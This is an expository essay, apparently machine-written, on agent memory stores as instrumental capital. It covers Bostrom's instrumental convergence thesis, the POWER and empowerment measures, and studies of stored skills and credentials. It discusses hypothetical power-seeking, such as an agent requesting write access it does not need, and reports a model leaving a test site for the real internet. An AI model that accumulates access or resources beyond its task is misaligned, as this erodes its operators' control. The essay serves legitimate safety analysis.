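# Skills, Credentials and Knowledge in Agent Memory as Instrumental Capital

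## Instrumental convergence and the memory of language-model agents

In a language-model agent, software usually called the harness connects a large language model to tools, so that the model's output can run a command, edit a file or send a message. Agents work in sessions, each of which is one run on a task. When a session ends, the harness clears the working context, which is the text the model was reading as it worked. Many agents also have a memory store outside the model, made up of notes, skill files, logs, databases or configuration that later sessions can read. Much of what the store holds is useful well beyond the task that produced it.

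Instrumental capital is the part of an agent's memory that could help the agent reach many different ends, whether or not it has any of those ends. The idea comes from an older thesis about artificial intelligence, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals (things they aim at for their own sake) would have reason to pursue some of the same means.

Suppose a company gives an office agent forty ordinary tasks over a few weeks, such as publishing a page, chasing an invoice, and finding out why a report failed to run. The agent does them as asked, and by the end its memory store holds a deployment script (the commands that put new code onto the company's servers), an access token (a string of characters that those servers accept as proof of a right to act), a list of helpful colleagues, and a map of the company's systems that shows which ones feed into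 others. Nobody set out to build this collection, and each item is there because some task needed it.

### The means that serve most goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, clarify their goals as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), protect that function from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

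Omohundro's stock example is a robot built only to win at chess. It cannot win games while switched off, so a capable planner with that single goal has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, although its designers never gave it a wish to survive. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro took resources to be space, time, free energy and matter, which are quite unlike the contents of an office agent's files. His list in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) came closer, adding money, computing power and information. In the same essay, he notes that an improvement in efficiency takes resources once, to discover and put in place, and then brings benefits over the whole life of the system, which is also true of a saved script.

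The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He named five categories: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He included in cognitive enhancement both better reasoning and, for the same reasons, many kinds of information.

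A memory store can hold some of these means outright and others only at one remove.

| Means | What a memory store can hold | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Better technology | The thing itself: working code and procedures | Deployment script |
| Better knowledge | The thing itself: facts, records, lessons | Map of the systems; contacts |
| Resources | A key to them, such as a password or token | Access token |
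| Self-preservation | Copies of notes and settings, which outlast a session but do not keep the model running | Nothing |
| Goal preservation | A written aim, which persists only if later sessions act on it | Nothing |

The contacts belong under knowledge because a list of people who answer questions is a substitute for knowing the answers. Bostrom noted, when qualifying his own thesis, that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Some of the people on the list can also approve things that the agent cannot.

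The last two rows matter because the office agent's store has no entries in them. It contains code, access and information, but no statement of what they are for beyond the tasks already done. Classic discussions of instrumental convergence start with an agent that has a goal and consider which means it would gather, whereas this store already contains the means but no goal.

### How an agent with fixed weights accumulates

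A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds to any given text. Most deployed agents run on a model whose weights stay fixed, because, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, continual retraining is expensive and complicated. An agent on a fixed model can still change from one week to the next, but the change has to come in through what the model reads. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) makes the same point: with a frozen model, past experience can affect decisions only through the context. (The alternative is to train stored experience into the weights after all, and *ENGRAM* (2026) does this for skills that pass a check.)

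Suppose the office agent's seventh task is to publish a change to the company's website. The model starts with the instruction and whatever else the harness has put in its context. It tries some commands, reads the error messages, and eventually finds a sequence of steps that works. Before the session ends, the agent or the harness saves those steps to the memory store as a script with a one-line description. The harness then clears the context, including the failed attempts and the reasoning, which are lost unless they were logged. In the nineteenth task, which involves a different site, the agent searches the store for anything about deployment. The search returns the script as text in the new context, and the agent runs it.

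*Memento-Skills* writes this down as a formula. Let $s$ be the situation the agent is in, $M$ the memory store, $c$ an item in the store and $a$ an action. Then

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

Here $p(a \mid s, c)$ is the probability that the frozen model takes action $a$ when it reads item $c$, and $\mu(c \mid s, M)$ is the probability that retrieval returns $c$. Summing their product over the store gives $\pi$, the behaviour of the agent as a whole. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model deploys correctly 20% of the time when it reads something irrelevant and 90% of the time when it reads the script, and retrieval finds the script in 80% of cases. Adding the script to the store then raises the agent's probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, with no change to the model $p$.

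A stored item has no effect until a session reads it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that coded 435 works on agents with lasting state, makes later use part of its definition of state, so state that no session ever reads is inert. The definition covers permissions, credentials and open commitments as well as ordinary memories. That breadth matters here because an access token is not a memory in the ordinary sense but still changes what the next session can do.

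*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much a memory store changes a frozen model's performance on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times and had around 700 policy documents to search. After every conversation, it was told whether it had been right or wrong, and it wrote a short rule of the form "when this, then that" into a store that had started empty. With only this verdict as feedback, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When the agent was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failed conversation, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline.

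These gains are large, but the authors work for the company that makes the memory system. The agents also attempted every task four times, so a rule written after the first attempt could be about that exact task. On the first attempt, the agents with memory did no better than the baseline, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from repeating the same task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a memory store changes what a frozen model accomplishes, but much weaker evidence that the stored items are general-purpose.

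In a second experiment in the same paper, which bears more directly on capital, Tablan and colleagues gave each of two models the frozen store that the other had built. Mistral Large's single-attempt success rate was 0.224 higher than it had been without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 0.066 higher. The stores covered the same bank tasks, so the caution about generality still applies, but a stored item can evidently be valuable to a model other than the one that wrote it. If the company in the example replaced the model behind its office agent tomorrow, the new one could start with the script, the token, the contacts and the map.

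### Having a resource, seeking it, and having a goal for it

Discussions of power in AI systems tend to run three things together, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that.

An agent *has* a resource when the resource is in its store and works. The office agent has access to the servers if the token is in its store and the servers accept it, regardless of how the token got there.

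An agent *seeks* a resource when it does more to get or keep it than its current task requires. The office agent would be seeking access if it needed to read one log file but asked the administrator for write access to every server in case that proved useful later. Identifying this behavior requires looking at a pattern of the agent's choices, not just at what its memory store contains.

A *persistent goal* is an aim that keeps directing an agent's choices across sessions without anyone restating it. The office agent's forty instructions were goals of a sort, but each ended when its session did.

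Any one of these can occur without the others. In the bank experiment, the agent accumulated rules without seeking them, because the harness prompted it to write one at the end of each conversation. An operator could also give the agent a standing instruction to save anything that might be reusable. The agent would then steadily acquire more than its tasks required, and an observer might well call this seeking, though the agent's only aim would be to follow that instruction. An agent can also have a persistent goal but nothing in its store that serves it.

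Skill and access are likewise separate. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, while a weak model can have broad credentials. They also warn against treating conversation context, episodic memory, a resumable task record, a learned skill and durable authority as interchangeable. That mistake would be easy to make with the office agent, whose script and token may be stored in the same folder. The script makes the agent better at deploying code, but the agent needs the token to deploy code at all, however skilled it is.

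Bostrom's thesis makes two claims. The first is that having certain means would help with most goals, which would be true of a memory store even if no agent ever opened it. The second is that agents will therefore seek those means, which requires an agent that has a goal and can see that the means would serve it (Bostrom thought this more likely the more intelligent the agent). Some philosophers dispute the inference from the first claim to the second. Bostrom himself disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that filing a tax return serves nearly everyone's goals, though nobody would normally call it a drive. The dispute matters less for stored capital than it might seem to, because a store can fill up through ordinary work even if the second claim is false.

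### The argument

The worry about agent memory can therefore do without any assumption about what agents want:

1. An agent with a memory store accumulates items from its tasks, and some of them are general-purpose means: code, access, contacts and knowledge that are useful outside the task that produced them.
2. General-purpose means raise the chance of success for most goals.
3. A later session can retrieve these items and act on them.
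4. So a growing store raises what a later goal could achieve, whatever that goal turns out to be.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because it applies to "whatever that goal turns out to be", while premise 2 covers only most goals. A deployment token, for example, is no help with a later request for a birthday poem. Premise 3 also has some unstated conditions: retrieval has to find the item, the token must not have expired, and the servers must still work the way the script assumes.

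Premise 2 has a subtler problem. In the standard formal model, as Bostrom notes, the value of information is the expected result of the best decisions made with it minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. That difference is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore whatever does not help. Language models, however, are poor at ignoring what they have just read. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that when an agent uses a single memory for everything, an instruction learned on one family of tasks can hurt performance on others. They therefore stored each skill under its own task family. Average performance was then 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed, so the agent with the growing shared memory did about 0.008 worse than the one with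 the unchanging memory. That gap is tiny and may be noise, but the shared memory showed no gain. Size alone is thus a bad guide to how much instrumental capital a memory holds, and a large memory may hold very little.

This objection applies more to advice than to access. A misleading note can make a session go worse, but a valid token still works when it is stored beside irrelevant files. For the office agent, the argument seems strongest for the token and the map, and a little weaker for the script. For the contacts, its strength depends on whether those people keep answering. Researchers have proposed measures, such as POWER and empowerment, that could replace these impressions with numbers without specifying a goal first.

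Even where the argument holds, it establishes only what a later goal *could* achieve. Whether that amounts to a danger depends on two questions.

The first question is whether a growing memory store raises the risk of harm when the agent, like the one in the example, takes on tasks only when someone assigns them and drops them when the session ends. The agent can misuse an access token by mistake, and an outsider can steal one, so the lack of a lasting goal does not obviously make the store safe.

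The second question is whether what the earlier tasks left behind would make a later goal easier to pursue. That goal could come from a user, an attacker or the agent's own reasoning. The office agent already has the token for the company's servers, while an agent that had to find its own way in would need time and would probably leave traces.

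## Measuring the value of stored resources without naming a goal

How much the office agent's token would help with a later goal depends on the goal, which nobody has chosen yet. There are still two ways to measure the token's value. POWER is the average of how well the agent could do at each of many possible goals. Empowerment leaves goals out and measures how far the agent's choice of action determines what happens next.

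### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER for a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number and plays the part of a goal. Turner and colleagues began from a view that many philosophers hold, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and wrote it as

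$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state and $R$ is a reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the agent waits for it. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from $s$ onwards if it made the best possible choices for $R$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ means an average over a distribution of reward functions, and whoever uses the measure has to choose that distribution.

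The rest of the formula corrects that average. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent collects it just for being in its current state. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

### The memory store as part of the state

POWER is defined for a state, so saving a file can change an agent's POWER only if the state includes the store. If the state included only the company's servers and websites, the office agent would be in the same state before and after it saved the deployment script, so its POWER would not change.

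Researchers who model language-model agents this way do include the store. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, added a memory space to the Markov decision process. Their value function depends on both the situation and the memory, and after every step the agent adds a record of what it faced, what it did and what reward it got. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the state consists of a memory bank, the current input and the history of the interaction. Both papers use the model to train agents on set tasks, but it will serve for measurement as well. Write the state as $(w, M)$, with $w$ for the world outside the agent and $M$ for the store. Saving an item changes $M$ to $M'$, and the item is worth

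$$\mathrm{POWER}(w, M') - \mathrm{POWER}(w, M)$$

The rewards must depend on $w$ alone. If each version of $M$ had its own reward, every possible wording of a note would count as a separate outcome, and an agent that could only write notes to itself would be rated very powerful.

### A script and a token

Suppose the office agent begins a session with a goal that nobody has told us about. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every end it could bring about be one step away and permanent (the technical word is "absorbing"), and draw the reward for each end independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The best plan is then always to go straight to the most rewarding end within reach and stay there. If $m$ is the reward at that end, the optimal value is

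$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma m + \gamma^2 m + \dots = R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,m$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $m$, so POWER is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws, where $n$ is the number of ends within reach. The chance that all $n$ draws fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the average is $n/(n+1)$.

The numbers in this example are invented. With an empty store, the agent can reach three ends: answering a question, drafting a document or messaging a colleague. The script alone adds one more, a trial deployment on a test server that requires no login. The token alone also adds one, reading the live servers' logs. With both, the agent can reach all five of these ends and also publish to any of the company's four live websites, for a total of nine.

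| In the store | Ends within reach | POWER | Gain over an empty store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.75 | |
| Script | 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Token | 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Script and token | 9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The separate gains add up to 0.10, but the two items together add 0.15. Economists would call them complements, since each is worth more when the other is present. The token adds 0.05 to an empty store and 0.10 to one that already holds the script. An administrator who judged each item by what it adds to an empty store would miss a third of their combined value.

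The formula doesn't guarantee this result and if anything makes it less likely, because an extra end adds less when many are already within reach. If the script and the token had opened nothing jointly, the agent would have had five ends and a POWER of 0.83, and the joint gain would have been smaller than the sum of the separate gains. A single website that required both would be enough to reverse this, giving the agent six ends and a POWER of 0.857.

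### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a quantity that would be useful to any organism or robot, so that designers would not need to invent a new measure of success for every task. Sugar is good for a bacterium and money is good for a person, they reasoned, because both bring more options. In the board game Othello, too, a player with more available moves is on average better off. They defined empowerment as

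$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register when the sequence is over. $I$ is mutual information: how many bits, on average, the sensor reading reveals about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions, $p(a^n)$, so the formula concerns what the agent could do. An agent with nine buttons that all open the same page has zero bits of empowerment, and so does an agent whose buttons each open a page at random.

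When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The office agent has 1.58 bits with an empty store, 2 bits with either item alone, and 3.17 bits with both. Adding both items gains 1.58 bits, while the gains from adding each one alone sum to only 0.83 bits, so the two items are complements on this measure as well.

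Klyubin and colleagues also gave a reason to count knowledge itself as a resource. An agent that knows the state of its surroundings may have more empowerment, even if it gains no new actions, just as a sender who knows the state of a noisy channel can sometimes send more information through it. The office agent's map of the company's systems would be knowledge of this kind.

However, the definition counts only effects that the agent perceives. Turning a page with the left or right hand is the same action to an agent that registers only which page is open. If the office agent emails a colleague who then reorganises a project, that influence doesn't count unless the agent eventually observes the result, so the measure could badly undervalue contacts.

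Turner and colleagues also objected that empowerment depends on a chosen horizon $n$, and that in some simple environments the result alternates depending on whether $n$ is odd or even. Measuring only at step $n$ also ignores what the agent could have gained earlier. They concluded that POWER suits Markov decision processes better, which is probably right in theory. But POWER requires the optimal value for every goal in the distribution, which is infeasible to compute for an agent browsing the web. Empowerment is easier to estimate because it requires only a record of actions and their results.

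### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built what they describe as the first empowerment estimator for agents that read and write text. They call it EELMA, and its target is a modified quantity, effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy (how it tends to act in each state), $a_t$ is the action it takes in state $s_t$, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. Song and colleagues drop the maximum and use the actions the agent actually takes, averaged over the states it visits.

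An unused token in a memory store raises both POWER and empowerment in the original sense, because the agent could use it. The token does not raise effective empowerment until a session uses it.

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each action leads to each state, but this fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. EELMA gets around the problem in four steps:

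1. Collect transcripts of the agent pursuing a variety of goals. The goals are there only to produce varied behavior and play no part in the calculation.
2. Turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, using a language model that gives similar texts similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that includes observations from other transcripts. The network does this once from the current observation alone and once from the observation together with the action.
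4. Subtract the first score for the true later observation from the second, and average the differences.

If knowing the action makes the future much easier to identify, the action must have influenced it, and the difference is large.

To check the estimates, Song and colleagues used two puzzles small enough for exact counting: a grid with boxes in the way, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves disks of different sizes between three rods. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values (1 would mean exactly the same order). The researchers then had a language model reword the observations. Counting was then off by 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 on the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA was off by 0.048 and 0.127. However, an appendix gives EELMA's average for the reworded Tower of Hanoi as 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295,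 so varied wording still seems to be a problem in the harder puzzle.

Song and colleagues' main hypothesis is that empowerment can serve as a proxy for general ability. They derived a bound under which higher empowerment guarantees higher average reward, provided that rewards are spread evenly over the states and the agent tends to choose the more rewarding actions. They then tested the link on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-contained copies of websites, with four models that have since been superseded. On three of the four sites, empowerment and reward were closely correlated (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). On the fourth, an online shop, they found no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for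 simpler measures such as the number of different states an agent visits.

A high score means that an agent's actions made a difference to something, whether or not the difference was useful. In the retail section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up many different invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which inflated its score while it failed at the tasks.

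In one of their experiments, "memory" means context within a single run, not a store kept across tasks, so the results aren't direct evidence about stored resources. The experiment varied how many of an agent's previous responses it could read, from none to three, and in the Tower of Hanoi the agent's empowerment rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. This shows that an agent has less control over a puzzle when it can't see its last few moves. Removing the instruction to reason step by step had a larger effect, lowering empowerment from 0.29 to 0.09 bits.

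### The login case

Song and colleagues' study of logins is more relevant to credentials. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically, but Song and colleagues turned this off for an online shop's administration site. Before starting any of the 182 tasks, the agent had to open a page listing usernames and passwords and type in the right ones.

GPT-4o, with its previous step in context, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never logged in, and neither did GPT-4o in 20 attempts without the previous step. Song and colleagues conclude that logging in required both memory and a capable enough model. Presumably an agent that could not see its previous step no longer had the password when it reached the login form.

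Logging in earned no reward in itself, but typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against -0.094 for invalid ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones -0.112. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, with only 22 invalid entries to compare. The lack of a clear difference for usernames fits how logins work, since a correct username achieves nothing until the correct password follows it.

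True empowerment cannot be negative. EELMA produced the figure of -0.094 because it only approximates empowerment from a limited sample, so the figure is best read as no detectable influence.

The result is valuable because it puts a number on a credential without anyone having specified what the access was for. But it does not yet measure the value of a stored credential, because the score is for typing the password, and the agent fetched the password afresh in each run. Storing the password in memory would let later sessions skip that step. Song and colleagues did not measure what this is worth, which could be done by running the same tasks with and without the stored password.

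The tasks required a login, and the prompt template printed in the paper includes the address of the password page, so the paper goes too far in presenting the case as a study of power-seeking. Its appendix acknowledges that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

### Which goals, and how good a player

The figures in the worked example depend heavily on the assumed goals. Suppose the next user wants exactly one of the nine ends, with each equally likely. POWER is then $n/9$: 0.33 with an empty store, 0.44 with one item and 1 with both. The joint gain is now three times the sum of the separate gains, up from one and a half times. If the next user only wants documents drafted, the whole store is worth nothing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and point out that some distributions of goals give a dead end the highest possible POWER.

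The result also depends on how one counts ends. The example treats the four websites as four ends with unrelated rewards, but a goal that favors publishing on one might well favor publishing on all of them. If they were a single end, POWER with both items would be 0.857 instead of 0.90. The same choices arise when someone uses such a measure to limit an agent, as in attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals.

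Some comparisons hold whatever the goals are. A store with both the script and the token can't have lower POWER than a store with only one, because adding an item puts no end out of reach. But how the script alone compares with the token alone depends on the goals. They tie at 0.80 only because the example treats all ends alike, and a user who cared mainly about server logs would rank the token higher. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar but more general conclusion that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

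The assumption of optimal play is a more serious problem for stored knowledge. $V^*_R$ is the value of the best possible choices, which include typing the right deployment commands without ever having seen them, or guessing a password. Strictly speaking, the script therefore adds nothing to POWER, because an optimal agent would type the same commands without it. The worked example avoided this problem by treating "run the script" and "use the token" as actions the agent can take only while the item is in the store.

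Turner and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix, where they compare it to a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore replace the best possible policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about. Their example is an environment with five end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among more than anyone could ever try. The agent's POWER rises as it learns more, though the environment stays the same. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.5 when the agent knows nothing and acts at random, and 0.75 once it has learned how to reach the three easy end states. It would be 0.83 if the agent knew how to reach all five.

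This second version is the right one for scripts, maps and lessons. It no longer guarantees that adding an item will never lower the score, but that matters little because Cheng and colleagues found that a real language model can perform worse with more in its memory.

Neither POWER nor empowerment predicts what an agent will do. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a state with a POWER of 0.75 or to one with 0.67. Going to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the others it is a detour. (Turner and colleagues also proved theorems about when optimal agents do tend to head for high POWER, but those need further conditions.)

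Bostrom's claim that agents will seek useful means therefore needs other support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such support is hard to find, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one. An office agent whose store has raised it from 0.75 to 0.90 may keep drafting documents indefinitely.

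## Stored skills and knowledge of the world

The office agent's deployment script and its map of the company's systems are both information that anyone can copy, and a copy works as well as the original. The script is a procedure, while the map is a set of facts. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) draws the same distinction between skills (reusable procedures and workflows) and memory (lasting facts and experience).

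Many stored items combine skills with knowledge of the world. A good model could probably work out the sequence of commands in a deployment script, but it could not work out the address of the particular server. An item's value to a later session depends a good deal on how much of it the model could not work out.

### From a finished task to a skill

After the office agent publishes its first website, its only record of the experience is a transcript. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system for agents that fix software bugs. Their transcripts were between 55,000 and 170,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and most of that was searching and dead ends. Often the agent also has to decide without outside help whether the task succeeded. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge each transcript, and its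 verdicts were right 72.7% of the time on a set of online shopping tasks. In simulations with better and worse judges, the results differed little between 70% and 90% accuracy, so mistaken verdicts may do less damage than one would expect.

The next step is to distil the transcript. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract the files involved, the cause of the bug, the fix and the tests. They arranged these in a document of about 270 tokens, with sections on finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. Ouyang and colleagues stored more abstract items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of strategy. Many of these items are warnings drawn from failures.

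The form of a stored record seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues gave an agent the record of a past bug that they knew was related to the new one. The agent fixed 26 of 99 bugs when the record was a four-part document, 24 when it was the raw transcript, and 23 when it was an ordinary summary, the same as with no memory. These differences are small and come from a single run, but they also measured the share of file and function names in each record that turned up in the agent's own work. It was 65% for the four-part document, 46% for the summary and 27% for the transcript. Ding and colleagues point out that distilling can also drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the summary still does well on tests of recall.

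A skill then needs a name and a place in an index. In the common file format, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions, and the top of that file gives the skill's name and a one-line description. Agents use the description to decide whether to open the rest, so a skill labeled only "useful commands" is unlikely to be opened. Memory systems like Chen and colleagues' turn each document into a list of numbers, much as EELMA does with observations, and look for the documents closest to the new task instead of relying on names.

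Retrieval still fails often. Chen and colleagues' system, which had a language model choose among the five closest documents, left the agent with the wrong precedent in almost a third of tasks. It found the related bug for 68.7% of tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best of four existing memory systems.

Even the right skill has to be adapted, since the second website will not have the same name or folder as the first. Weaker models may struggle with this. Chen and colleagues found that the short document raised the share of bugs fixed by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by 4.0 percentage points, but the gain was only 1.0 point when the model could also see the edits from the earlier run. They suspect that it copied edits it should have changed.

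Finally the agent runs the skill, and any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the new task. In one test by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, an agent had to compute the mass of an object from a 3D scan. Another session had written a skill for the job, with a firm note that the coordinates were in millimetres. The agent ran the script in both attempts, converted the units and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, with every other step correct. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the data were perhaps ambiguous.)

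### From observations to a map

Suppose the office agent notices in one session that the invoicing report reads from the customer database. In another, a colleague mentions that the database goes offline on Sunday nights. If the agent saved both facts, it can work out in a later session why the invoicing report fails on Mondays, even though neither earlier session contained the full explanation.

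To build this map, the agent has to record each observation with its date and source, recognise when two sessions involved the same database, and connect the entries. Each of these steps can fail. If the agent wrote "customer DB" in one session and "CRM" in the other, it may never connect them. A stored guess can also look exactly like an observation. The map covers only the places where tasks have taken the agent, so a gap may mean that nothing is there or that the agent hasn't looked.

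### How much stored skills help

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison of agents with and without skills. It covered 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work, each with an automatic test of the result. The skills came from public collections and from contributors' own professional experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without.

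On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Some individual tasks changed far more. In one, agents had to find the river stations at risk of flooding, and those without a skill passed only 1.9% of the time because they improvised their statistics. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills made results slightly worse, often because the instructions led the agent to use a more complicated method than the task required.

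These results come from better-than-average skills. Li and colleagues rated the benchmark's skills 10.1 out of 12 for quality, against an average of 6.2 for publicly shared skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) argues that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests like this one, where someone picks the right skill for the task and the agent has no memory of earlier work. Results from different papers also may not be comparable, because the task set has changed between versions of SkillsBench (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

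Ouyang and colleagues' experiment is closer to the office agent's situation, because nobody supplied the lessons. Their agents started with an empty store and added to it as they worked through the tasks one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, the benchmark of copied websites. "Workflow memory" is an earlier method that saves only the routines from successful runs.

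| Model | No memory | Workflow memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

On a benchmark of real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Learning from failure accounts for part of the benefit. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, and 46.5% with lessons from successes alone. When it succeeded, it also averaged 4.7 steps instead of 6.8.

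Memory sometimes lowers costs more clearly than it raises success rates. Chen and colleagues' full system fixed 27.6% of bugs, compared with 24.9% without memory. That difference is not statistically significant, but the full system also cut the cost per task by 17%.

### Skills written by people and skills written by agents

Li and colleagues also asked whether agents could write their own skills. One session examined the task and its environment and was told to write a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. All three combinations they tested scored lower than with no skills, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. The supplied skills had raised the scores of the same three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

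The drop is weak evidence against skills distilled from experience, because the model had not done the task when it wrote the skills and so could mostly write down only what it already knew. In ten of the twelve transcripts that Li and colleagues examined from two of the combinations, the agent also never opened the skills. It's hard to see how unread skills could account for the whole drop.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Its agent creates, tests and revises skills, which the experiment then gave to a different agent, Hermes. Hermes completed 37.24% of tasks with no skills, 48.02% with skills written by people and 51.90% with skills from MUSE-Autoskill. It completed 45.97% with skills by Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, and 37.01% with skills by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Results varied more among the agent-written skills than between the best of them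 and the human-written ones, so the way an agent writes and checks a skill probably matters more than whether the author is human. However, the paper promotes the system it tests, and the experiment gave the skills to only one agent.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that saving skills drawn from past tasks raised agents' success on ordinary work in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method. However, the saved skills also preserved harmful steps from the earlier tasks.

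### Do the skills help with unlike tasks?

The gains are much smaller on tasks unlike those that produced the skills, and these gains are the important ones because instrumental capital is supposed to serve many ends.

Of the 29 WebArena tasks that involve more than one website, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 10.3% without memory, 13.8% with Ouyang and colleagues' strategies and 3.4% with workflow memory. With so few tasks, those differences amount to one more success and two fewer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with strategies and worse with workflow memory. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a harder transfer, to websites in a different line of business, on the Mind2Web benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of individual steps right, up from 31.9%, and completed 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

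*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a skill can be narrow even when its name sounds general. In the experiment, an agent used a skill for handling PDF files to write summaries for executives in one job and to load data for analysis in another. Compared with the skill the agent started with, a version refined in the same job raised performance by 11.7 and 6.2 points, while a version refined in the other job lowered it by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

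Some benefit carries over when two tasks call for the same kind of thinking. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) swapped skill libraries between two sets of questions, one about encyclopedia articles and one about long conversations, that both require combining several pieces of evidence. The borrowed libraries added 1.3 and 1.8 points over an empty library. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a robot skill from another task saved both tested agents time but raised first-attempt success for only one of them.

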